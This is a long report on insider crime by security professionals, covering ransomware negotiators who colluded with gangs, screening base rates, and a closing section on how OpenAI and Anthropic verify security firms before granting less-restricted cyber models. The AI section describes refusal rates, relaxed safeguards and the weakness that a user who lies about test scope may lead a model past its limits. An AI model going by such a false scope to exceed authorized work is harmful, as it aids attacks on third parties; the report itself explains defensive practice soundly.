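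Outsiders found these people because their employers had no access to much of the evidence. Martino's private messages were on a criminal gang's website and in a messaging app, and Williams's code was found with a foreign seller. Unnamed sources told Thaler's publication that the December 2023 operation against BlackCat first revealed Martino's alleged collusion. This is plausible because the FBI had infiltrated the gang's systems, and one of his two private channels ran through them.

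If the sources are right, almost 16 months passed between that operation and the call to DigitalMint, and Martino was still working there as a negotiator. Investigators may not have known his name for much of that time. They also had good reason to keep quiet, because a warning to his employer could have reached him. The FBI seized the cryptocurrency at his home on the same day the department contacted DigitalMint, so the authorities probably planned the two together.

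Martin contacted Goldberg and was "freaking out" about the seizure, according to an FBI affidavit quoted in Breached Company's *The Shocking Case That’s Rocking the Cybersecurity Industry*. Martin kept his job for another 75 days, until the Justice Department told DigitalMint that it was investigating him too. DigitalMint says that nothing at the time suggested a link between this second investigation and its business.

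About two weeks later, DigitalMint's president, Marc Grens, told partner organizations about the investigation of an unnamed employee and called that person's actions isolated, according to one anonymous source in Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Whether Negotiator Took Slice of Hacker Payments* (2025). If the source is accurate, Grens said this after the firm had dismissed two negotiators who were under federal investigation. The firm may have believed at the time that the cases were unrelated, or the authorities may have limited what it could say.

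Either way, some partners seem to have waited three months for the news. A victim who hired DigitalMint that May would have had no obvious way to learn that the firm had just fired a negotiator suspected of betraying clients. ComplexDiscovery's *The negotiator was the leak* suggests that clients check whether their contracts require a response firm to disclose government investigations of the staff assigned to them. Such a clause would need an exception for secret investigations. In April 2025 Martino already knew he was under investigation, but the authorities hadn't yet approached Goldberg or Martin, and disclosure could have alerted them.

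### What each kind of check tests

A criminal-record check shows whether the courts it covers have convicted the applicant, and some checks also show pending charges. These checks are cheap and fairly objective, but they can't distinguish someone who has never committed a crime from an offender who hasn't been caught. There is no public sign that Martino, Martin, Goldberg, Williams or van der Stap had a conviction when their employers hired them.

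A criminal-record check can miss an offender even after his employer has found out. DigitalMint fired Martino in April 2025, but the charge against him stayed sealed until March 2026, so for eleven months another firm could have run a check on him and found nothing. A web search would have been more useful, at least from July 2025, when the trade publication Cyber Risk Insurer named him as the person under investigation.

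A reference covers only what a former boss saw and is willing to repeat. Many companies will confirm only job titles and dates, which shows little more than whether the applicant lied on a resume. Even a frank reference is limited to the visible part of someone's work, and these offenders could be good at that part. Baratta, a writer at *The American Prospect*, notes that DigitalMint featured Martin in an employee spotlight a few months before his indictment and thanked him for his "hard work, dedication, and ongoing commitment". In May 2024, a year after he and his partners extorted the Tampa medical device company, Martin spoke at a law conference in Texas about negotiating ransoms for victims. Anyone who called DigitalMint about him in early 2025 would probably have heard sincere praise.

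A security clearance is a government's decision that someone can be trusted with secrets. Investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and personal conduct as well as convictions, and they can repeat the checks later. They judge whether a person seems likely to give in to pressure or temptation, which is closer to what an employer wants to know, but their judgment is still a forecast. Williams must have passed demanding checks to work in signals intelligence, and the Australian officials who approved him may have judged him correctly at the time.

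US clearance guidelines treat both heavy debt and unexplained wealth as warning signs, so clearance-style questions about money might have turned up something in two of the other cases. Goldberg said he was in debt. Martino and his wife bought a bayfront house for $1.791 million in February 2024, and CyberScoop found a report listing it as the week's second-largest real estate transaction.

Neither sign would have proved much. Plenty of honest people are in debt, and a well-paid couple can buy an expensive house with a mortgage or family money. Martino also worked remotely, so his managers may never have heard about the house. Money problems are a reason to ask questions, but an employer that asks everyone about their finances should expect many harmless answers.

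A code of conduct shows that people have seen the rules and agreed to them, but it doesn't check their past. It helps honest people who are unsure where the limits are and makes it easier to remove anyone who breaks the rules. More than 100 volunteers at the Dutch institute, including van der Stap, had endorsed its code. When the institute heard about his arrest, it blocked his account and suspended his membership.

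The institute then looked into whether he had misused its knowledge or resources and found "no concrete evidence of such abuse". That is somewhat reassuring, but the statement appeared a day after the arrest became public, so unless the institute had heard earlier, its investigation had lasted about a day. The police hadn't asked it for any data, so it also lacked whatever they had found on his devices.

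### The Akhter brothers

In June 2015, twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty in a federal court in Virginia to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into computers, including government ones. The court sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months, and Sohaib to two years. By February 2025, both were working for a company in Washington, DC, that provided software and services to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them.

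FDIC OIG's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, an announcement from the watchdog for the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes their later conduct. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in a database their employer maintained, and someone then used it to get into the complainant's email.

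The company discovered Sohaib's conviction later that month and fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18. Over the next several hours, according to the evidence at trial, they deleted about 96 databases of government information. A jury has convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He was due to be sentenced on September 9, 2026. The verdict didn't cover Muneeb, his co-defendant.

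The brothers weren't security professionals, but their case is a useful contrast because the simplest check, a search of federal court records, should have found both men. The announcement doesn't explain what the company checked when it hired them or how it found the conviction. The company may have searched only state or county records, which generally leave out federal cases.

An employer can reasonably hire someone with a hacking conviction, since some people reform and the security industry has long hired former hackers. But the employer has to know about the conviction to make that decision and to keep the new hire away from other people's passwords. This company seems to have given the brothers broad access without knowing.

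It also handled the dismissal badly. The brothers could evidently still reach the databases after the meeting had begun, and someone who administers a client's systems can do a great deal of damage during such a meeting. DigitalMint handled Martino's dismissal better. It suspended his access the day it heard about the investigation and dismissed him the next day.

### Controls inside a response firm

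Checks at hiring would have missed most of these people, so a firm also has to limit what its staff can do unseen. An obvious measure is to put two people on every negotiation, but Martino wrote privately to the gang even though DigitalMint had done something like this in the hospitality company's case. He told the gang "im working on this with a team member" and added that he would sign in when he could.

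The colleague may have made the betrayal less convenient but didn't expose it, because Martino did the damage outside the official chat. A second negotiator would be more useful in a different role, such as taking over the case for a few days while the first has no access to it. Banks make some employees take leave for a similar reason, since a fraud that needs daily attention tends to be discovered when someone else does the job. Martino could still have used the private channel during his days off, but he would have known less about what the client was planning.

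ComplexDiscovery recommends limiting who sees insurance details. A victim's lawyers would give the negotiating firm the policy limit only if the negotiating plan required it. This would have kept the limit from Martino, though perhaps not from BlackCat, since he advised the gang to look for the policy in the stolen files. He also sold information that was never in any file, such as how badly the client needed the decryption tool, and a negotiator can hardly work without that kind of information.

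A client could go further and give the negotiator a false limit. A company that could pay $5 million might say its maximum is $3 million. If the negotiator is honest, the company can still authorize more later. If the negotiator leaks the figure, the attackers will aim for $3 million, which is less than they would have demanded had they known the real limit. It would also be suspicious if the demand suddenly dropped from $10 million to almost exactly $3 million before the negotiator had offered anything close to that, though not conclusive, because a gang might choose such a round number anyway. The deception could backfire if an honest negotiator gave up on a deal that the company could have afforded.

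ComplexDiscovery also recommends that firms keep all contact with attackers on logged channels and record who views negotiation information. These access records are more useful after a leak than before one. If an insurer learned that attackers knew a client's private limit, the records could narrow the suspects to the four or five people who had opened the file. They wouldn't have singled out Martino in advance, because opening those files was part of his job.

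Some response firms separate negotiating from paying. Unit 42, the response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, negotiates for clients but won't make ransom payments, according to CyberScoop's *The thin line between saving a company and funding a crime*. Separating the two removes one way for a dishonest employee to divert money, but it would not have stopped Martino, whose money came from the gang after the client had paid.

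Coveware has a rule against accepting clients referred by attackers. Its chief executive, Bill Siegel, told Baratta that he agrees with victims who find this very unfair, but that the firm "can't have a thread of connectivity" to the criminals. Breached Company recounts that a former employee of another firm, Proven Data, told ProPublica that the SamSam ransomware gang used to recommend Proven Data to victims. Coveware's rule is meant to stop a firm from getting too close to a gang, but it wouldn't have caught a lone negotiator whose clients came through normal channels, as DigitalMint says most of its clients do.

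Whoever investigates a suspected leak should have no stake in the outcome. Trenchant's inquiry, which Williams himself supervised, is the extreme example, but DigitalMint had a milder conflict of interest in reviewing Martino's work, because it would face claims from more clients if it found more crimes. Its chief executive told the Chicago Sun-Times that the review had found "no evidence of other criminal conduct" beyond the charges. But unless the firm had the private messages, it was rereading official chats that had looked normal the first time. An outside investigator working for the affected insurers could at least compare Martino's results with those of other negotiators.

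### Changes since 2025

DigitalMint has announced the most changes, including the logged platform and the co-founder's oversight of each case. It will also give its negotiators' details to the Department of Homeland Security, The Record reports. The registry that the firm is discussing with the department could be more useful if other firms join. To improve on a criminal-record check, it would have to list people fired for misconduct as well as people convicted in court. That would cover the eleven months when Martino's record was clean, but the registry would also need a fair way to remove negotiators who were wrongly accused. Trenchant fired a developer who may well have been innocent, and employers could have seen a registry entry every time he applied for a job afterward.

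After Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty, Jon DiMaggio, a researcher who has infiltrated ransomware gangs, told CyberScoop that ransomware negotiators have "no peer review" and no recognized organization to certify them or hold them to account. He wants a standard framework with vetted negotiators, recorded communications, and anonymized reviews after each case.

Others in the industry are wary of opening negotiations to outsiders. Steve Elovitz of Unit 42 argued that close scrutiny of the talks "could inhibit the good guys more than the bad", though he thought payments could use more scrutiny. Kurtis Minder, who has negotiated hundreds of cases, doubted that firms could share their negotiations widely without compromising the practice. Their concern is reasonable for published transcripts, which would teach gangs how negotiators work, but much weaker if an insurer or auditor reads the transcripts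 in confidence.

Some large firms, such as CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant, avoid the problem by not negotiating ransoms. Mandiant gives clients who are considering payment a list of specialist firms. This protects the large firms from having a negotiator on staff who does what Martino did, but the client still has to trust a negotiator, who may work for a smaller company with fewer resources for supervising its staff.

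Insurers could probably change practice fastest, because a response firm dropped from their panels of approved firms loses much of its business. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether insurers and lawyers would add new safeguards to their panel requirements, according to ComplexDiscovery, which said their contracts had "catching up to do". DigitalMint told Thaler that the vast majority of insurers had remained supportive, but an anonymous industry insider told Baratta that the rest of the trade had lost confidence in the firm. Neither source is neutral, and both accounts could be partly true if insurers still approve DigitalMint but send it fewer cases.

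Siegel thinks the industry could learn from kidnap-and-ransom insurance, which has relied on the same arrangement of insurers, clients and specialist negotiators for decades. He said kidnap specialists had already worked through many of the same issues, but their business is too insular for the lessons to spread easily. Ransomware victims have little time to work through these issues and are in no position to bargain over audit rights during an attack, so ComplexDiscovery advises settling those terms beforehand.

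## How rare such offenders are, and what that does to screening

About 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024, according to *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) by ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff. That appears to be the latest count. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports a survey of 16,029 people but omits the usual estimate of how many more workers employers need.

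There doesn't seem to be an official count of security professionals charged with intrusion, extortion or related crimes. The cases described above involve 16 people charged since 2000, including Martino, Williams and Pinhasi. Courts have convicted 12 of them, most after guilty pleas. The other four are Pinhasi, Bowie and the two people from the South Korean data-recovery firm.

Sixteen prosecuted offenders in a workforce of 5.5 million is about one in 340,000. This rate is crude and almost certainly far too low. Comparing 26 years of prosecutions with one year's workforce overstates how common offenders are at any one time, but the cases missing from the count probably understate it by much more.

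### Why prosecutions undercount

An offender is counted only if somebody notices the crime, connects it to a person and tells the police, and a prosecutor then brings charges that become public. Martino and Williams each committed crimes for more than two years before their employers found out, and a careful offender who attacks strangers may never be identified.

About three-quarters of companies that have an insider incident don't report it to law enforcement, according to Dark Reading's *Watch The Watchers* (2012). *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) lists the usual reasons: too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence, and fear of bad publicity. Underreporting doesn't justify multiplying the 16 by four, because most insider incidents are much less serious than extortion, and police or federal agents found the main offenders here without a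 report from the employer.

People who screen for spies have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, suggests how to estimate the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for. One could start with the 139 known American spies from 1940 to 1994, then add guesses for those the government caught quietly and those it never caught. The council also noted that one major spy had been caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.

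The examples below assume that 1 in 10,000 security workers is an offender, though nobody knows whether that rate is right. At that rate, 550 offenders would be working in security worldwide, about 34 times the number counted above.

### Asking security professionals

Surveys give far higher numbers. Osterman Research's *White Hat, Black Hat and the Emergence of the Gray Hat* (2018) reports that security professionals believed 4.6% of their colleagues were "gray hats". In Britain the figure was 7.9%. Across the whole workforce, 4.6% would be about 250,000 people.

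Osterman surveyed 900 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Singapore in May and June 2018, according to SecurityWeek. All worked on security at organizations with 200 to 10,000 employees, so the survey excluded small security consultancies. Malwarebytes, which sponsored the survey, sells security software and benefits when companies worry about crime.

The bigger problem is that the 4.6% measures suspicion. Intelligent CISO reports that the survey defined gray hats as people who take part in crime while also working as legitimate security professionals. Elsewhere the term often covers activists, or people who look for flaws without permission but mean no harm, and some respondents may have been thinking of them.

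Osterman also asked respondents about their own experience with criminal hacking. Twelve percent admitted that they had considered taking part, 22% said someone had approached them about it, and 41% knew or had known someone who had done it. None of these figures measures the rate of offending, because people who consider a crime may never commit it, an approach could be a single message from a stranger, and dozens of respondents could know the same offender.

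An anonymous survey that asked "have you extorted a company?" wouldn't do much better. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 900 will probably contain no offenders, and any it did contain would have good reason to say no. But if 1% of respondents misread the question or answer as a joke, nine will say yes.

CIISec, a British professional body, looked for offenders by commissioning a former police officer to read job adverts on dark-web forums from June to December 2023, according to TechInformed's *CIISec warns cybersecurity staff risk breaking bad on the dark web*. He found penetration testers and software developers, among others, offering their skills. Datacentre Solutions' *Increase salaries or risk losing workers to cybercrime* quotes the lead investigator as saying that long experience makes moonlighting professionals relatively easy to spot. He may be right, but anyone can claim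 a day job in an anonymous advert. The review is decent evidence that some professionals are for hire, but it doesn't show how many, or whether higher salaries would keep them honest.

### Screening 100,000 people

Suppose a check flags 80% of offenders and only 1% of innocent people. Few real checks are likely to be that good. If 1 in 10,000 people is an offender and employers use the check on 100,000 staff, the results look like this:

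| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent people | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 people flagged, or 0.8%, are guilty. Any given innocent person is unlikely to be flagged, but there are so many innocent people that they make up nearly all of those who are.

More generally, if *p* is the base rate, the share of flagged people who are guilty is:

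0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

A flagged person is about 79 times as likely to be an offender as the average employee, but the probability is still small because so few employees are offenders.

Real tests can be much worse. The National Research Council considered a hypothetical lie detector that was more accurate than it thought polygraphs were likely to be in practice. If set to catch 80% of spies in a workforce where 1 in 1,000 is a spy, it would wrongly flag about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught, or 16% of innocent staff. With that error rate, the table above would have about 16,000 innocent people flagged alongside the same 8 offenders. The council called the evidence for polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak", and the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) announced the council's advice that the government not rely on polygraphs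 to screen employees. The same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, including a questionnaire or monitoring software.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running an equally accurate check on the 1,008 people already flagged would leave about 6 offenders and 10 innocent people, so nearly 40% of those flagged twice would be offenders. But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a credit report and an interview about money will both flag an honest employee who is in debt.

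The same check works far better once there is a crime to investigate. If only 20 people could have taken a stolen file, and one of them did, the base rate is 1 in 20 and someone the check flags is about 81% likely to be guilty. This is why access records help more after a leak than before one.

### The chance that a firm has an offender

A client or an insurer may care less about any one employee than about whether a firm employs an offender at all. If each person has a probability *p* of being one, each is honest with probability 1 − *p*. In a firm of *n* people, the chance that everyone is honest is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one offender is therefore:

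1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 10% for a firm of 1,000 people and 63% for one of 10,000. The next table also shows what happens if offenders are ten times rarer or ten times more common:

| Base rate | Guilty share of people flagged | Firm of 100 | Firm of 1,000 | Firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
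| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The conclusion about screening holds at all three rates, since more than 90% of the people flagged are innocent even in the bottom row. The conclusion about firms depends on the rate, because a firm of 1,000 very probably has no such offender at the lowest rate and probably has at least one at the highest. The evidence is too poor to say which rate is closer to the truth.

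Anyone who relies on many small firms is exposed to the staff of all of them, even though each firm looks safe in this table. An insurer whose panel has 20 response firms with 250 employees each is trusting 5,000 people. At the middle rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is an offender.

The formula also casts doubt on the Osterman survey. If 4.6% of security workers were criminals, someone who knew 100 colleagues well enough to hear about their crimes would have a 99% chance of knowing one. Only 41% of respondents said they did. The two figures are consistent if people typically know only 11 colleagues that well, which is possible. Otherwise, respondents suspected many more people than they knew to be criminals.

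### When offenders aren't independent

The formula assumes that each employee's honesty is independent of the others'. Martino and Martin, who both negotiated for DigitalMint, show how that assumption can fail. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers about 1,100 malicious insiders, of whom 11.5% worked with at least one other insider and 21.3% with at least one outsider. In testimony to Congress, the institute gave higher figures for financial companies, where it said almost half of malicious insiders colluded with outsiders and a third recruited other insiders.

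For a given total number of offenders, a firm is less likely to employ any if offenders conspire with colleagues. Suppose there are 100 firms with 1,000 staff each and ten offenders among them. If the offenders are scattered at random, each firm has about a 10% chance of employing at least one. If they come in pairs of colleagues, the chance falls to about 5%, because there are only five pairs. But a firm with a pair is worse off than a firm with a lone offender, because two conspirators can approve each other's work and defeat a rule that requires two people for every sensitive task.

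Firms also differ in how they hire, what they pay and who owns them. A dishonest owner can draw several employees into a fraud, so the average rate may be far too high for most firms and far too low for a few. The formula still holds when an employee works with outsiders, unless a gang targets several people at the same firm.

### What predicts insider crime

Much of the research on insider crime comes from CERT, a program at the Software Engineering Institute that has worked with the US Secret Service since 2001. The seventh edition of CERT's guide for employers (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Requiring a court finding makes the facts of each case fairly dependable, but it also means the collection has no honest employees to compare the offenders with.

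The earlier CERT studies counted warning signs, though they didn't all define them in the same way:

| Study | Cases | Earlier arrest or criminal record | Seen as a problem at work | Disgruntled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance, 2004 | 23 | More than 25% | 15% to 27% | Not given |
| Sabotage, 2005 | 49 | 30% | 80% | 57% |
| Financial fraud, 2012 | 80 | Not given | 33% | 17% |

The 2004 figures come from two sources published that year. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* says 27% had come to a supervisor's or co-worker's attention, and CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* says 15% were considered troublesome. The 2005 figures are from Keeney and colleagues. For 2012, TechTarget's *IT sabotage* gives the percentages, and Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services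 sector* gives the number of cases.

An earlier arrest, which 30% of the saboteurs had, is a useful warning only if it is less common among honest employees. If 15% of honest employees have one, an arrest doubles the chance that someone is an offender, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A criminal-record check would apparently have found nothing on the main security offenders when their employers hired them, so for this kind of crime it probably catches far fewer than the 80% assumed above.

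Although 80% of saboteurs had behaved worryingly at work, that behavior included lateness, arguments with coworkers and poor performance, which are common among people who never sabotage anything. If a fifth of honest staff have done something similar, such behavior raises the risk to about 1 in 2,500. Keeney and colleagues also worked backward from known crimes, so company representatives, knowing the outcome, may have remembered warning signs they would otherwise have forgotten.

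Sabotage is also a poor basis for generalizing about these offenders. Keeney and colleagues left out cases whose main motive was money, and 84% of their saboteurs wanted revenge at least in part, whereas Martino, Goldberg and Williams were after money. The financial cases are a closer match, and in those, managers had not considered most offenders difficult or disgruntled. Gardner and colleagues list emerging financial problems, another possible warning sign, in only 33 incidents, compared with 375 for losing a job. Court records may often leave out a defendant's finances, so the true figure for financial problems could be much higher.

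Hiring checks can also come too early to reveal a problem. In the 2012 fraud cases, insiders had been in their jobs for more than five years on average before they began stealing, and their employers took nearly three more years to find out, according to Software Engineering Institute's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* (2012). Repeating the checks every few years would at least give them a chance of finding something new.

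Personality tests look no better for screening. University at Buffalo researchers (2020) studied college students in computer science and management and found that those drawn to hacking, whether to protect systems or attack them, tended to be manipulative, deceitful and insensitive. Those drawn to criminal hacking were thrill-seekers, while the would-be defenders tended to be narcissists. A company that rejected everyone with these traits might lose many of its best penetration testers. Because the subjects were students rather than criminals, the study can't show that thrill-seeking predicts actual crime.

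Monitoring computer accounts has a mixed record. In 60% of the sabotage cases the insider used a compromised account, such as a colleague's login, and in 92% of those cases the account had shown no sign of suspicious activity before the first attack. Other people were often better placed to notice, and in 31% of the sabotage cases somebody else, most often a coworker, knew about the insider's plans or activities. An employer would probably get more from giving staff a safe way to report something specific than from software that scores their moods, because a coworker who has heard about a plan can identify one person, while the software has to screen thousands.

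### The cost of suspecting the innocent

Whether a screening check is worth using depends heavily on what the employer does with the results. If a quiet review of each flagged person costs $2,000, reviewing all 1,008 people in the earlier example would cost about $2 million, or about $250,000 for each of the eight offenders. DigitalMint's clients paid more than $250,000 in four of Martino's five cases, so the review could be good value if it identified the offenders. Firing everyone the check flagged would remove the eight offenders along with about 1,000 innocent people.

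Even a quiet review can do harm. The National Research Council warned that routine screening can lower morale and discourage good people from applying, and that employers who trust a weak test may relax their other precautions. It also said that a test that catches almost nobody may still deter some people. That effect is hard to check, and it weakens once staff learn that nobody fails.

Security professionals are especially easy to suspect wrongly because their ordinary work can look like a crime. Iowa's court administration had hired Coalfire, a Colorado company, to test the security of its buildings and network. On September 11, 2019, officers answering an alarm found two Coalfire penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, inside the Dallas County courthouse. Authorities charged them with burglary and held them on $100,000 bail, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

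According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), six officers had already confirmed DeMercurio and Wynn's identities and authorization and told them they could go. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and sent them to jail. They faced up to seven years in prison. Leonard told The Daily Swig that the pair "went outside the scope of their contract" (*Red teamers exonerated*).

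Their client, the Iowa Judicial Branch, gave that view some support. It confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. DeMercurio and Wynn say the client had authorized physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Whoever was right, the dispute was over the terms of the contract, and the two men were plainly not burglars.

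By January 2020 the men faced charges of trespass rather than burglary, according to The Daily Swig. iNFOnews' *Charges dropped against men who broke into Iowa courthouses* reports that prosecutors dropped those charges on January 30 and a judge dismissed the case. Six years later, Dallas County and Leonard agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit, according to a statement by the men's lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz wrote that the arrest had ruined reputations the men had built over many years, and that the Judicial Branch had made matters worse by distancing itself from them.

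These arrests, which no screening test caused, show what a background check can pick up. For more than four months, an employer looking for pending charges would have found two men accused of a crime, first burglary and then trespass. Their arrests would also have put them in the same category as the 30% of CERT's saboteurs who had an arrest history. The Trenchant developer who lost his job over Williams's thefts has no such public record to explain to a future employer, but he also has no dismissed charge or settlement to show.

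## What AI companies verify before giving security firms a more permissive model

AI companies have much the same problem as the officers who found Coalfire's testers in the courthouse, because honest security work and crime can look alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request reads the same whether the user wants to fix the software or break into it.

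OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and runs separate automated filters that look for suspicious activity. Both safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

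Trusted access programs relax these safeguards for approved users. How much that helps depends on which safeguard the company relaxes, as a test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits and getting around login checks:

| Model and safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
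| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model trained for security work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, its successor | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test because the general model still refused. The test covered only the most sensitive requests, so removing the filters may help much more with everyday defensive work.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, but it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to also be better at finding zero-days and writing exploits. The company then used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control of a machine. Exploit brokers pay for flaws like these, so it matters a great deal who gets the model.

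An AI company can grant organization-level approval, which covers a security firm as a whole and lets the firm decide which of its staff get the more permissive model. It can also use individual verification, checking the identity or record of each person who will use the model.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began its trusted access program as a pilot on February 5, 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward checking who uses them. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

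However, any limited release involves choosing who gets access. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participating organizations. Eight were banks or other financial companies, and most of the rest were well-known technology or security firms.

By May the program had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for a test environment but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure, agreed to try it on a live server.

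OpenAI introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10 and said they were open to approved individuals and organizations. By November 30, individuals could apply only for Blue, according to OpenAI's help page, though a few had Red as an exception. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. As its models have become more capable, OpenAI seems to have relied more on approving organizations for its most permissive access.

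These were the levels on November 30:

| Access | Who can apply | Intended work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and repairing code | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized security tests and vulnerability research | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
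| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations, with separate approval | The same kinds of work | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Someone with Blue access gets fewer refusals than usual from the general model GPT-6 Astra only if their employer has approval for Red.

### How a firm gets Daybreak

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the process for companies:

1. The firm fills in a form, which one of its administrators must approve and submit. OpenAI may ask about the firm's security capabilities and the work it has in mind.
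2. Persona, an outside verification company, emails the firm's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of an identity check.
3. OpenAI conducts its own "eligibility and suitability checks".
4. If it approves the firm, OpenAI confirms which tier, models and accounts the approval covers.
5. The firm's administrators switch on access for the people or software projects they choose.

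OpenAI decides whether to approve the firm, and buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Its guide doesn't explain what the third step involves. The help page lists some general factors, including trust, risk and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely, but a firm can't tell from these how close it is to being approved.

The security firm decides which of its employees can use the model. In June, OpenAI told customers who wanted to give only certain employees access to arrange a separate internal account with OpenAI staff. Administrators can now do this themselves by giving access to particular roles. This is more convenient and probably safer, since a firm is more likely to use a restriction that takes a few minutes to set up.

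For software projects, the administrator enables a project rather than a person, and the software identifies itself with a secret key. OpenAI can tell which project sent a request, but the key alone doesn't show which employee sent it. To identify the employee, the firm would need its own records of who used the key and when.

OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside other safeguards.

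### What approved users still can't do

Users of OpenAI's Daybreak may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI enforces this partly through legal attestations, which are formal promises by the customer. Its public guidance doesn't mention checking the contract for a particular test. Doing so would be hard, as Coalfire's dispute with its client showed.

The rules are also awkward for firms that test other companies' systems. The help page allows work on someone else's system with permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak use. A penetration testing firm could have its client's permission and still break the onboarding guide's rule. OpenAI refers customers with external work to a separate partner program.

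Other controls protect the account. Since September 1, individuals have had to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Organizations with Red access must use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage all its staff logins in one place. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface must also come from internet addresses the firm has registered on an IP allowlist.

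These measures make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account, but they do much less to stop a dishonest employee, who has a genuine login and usually works from a registered address. The allowlist might stop that employee from using a copied project key at home, unless they can connect to the firm's network from there.

OpenAI said in May that its safeguards still blocked Red users from activities such as stealing credentials and attacking third parties' systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help keep the model from going beyond an authorized test, but if the user lies about the scope, the model may accept the false one.

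OpenAI also monitors for misuse. In August it said it would introduce better monitoring in the following weeks, but gave no details.

### Anthropic's route from 50 organizations to individuals

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. The participants included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

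Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, and Anthropic added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet strict security requirements before they got access.

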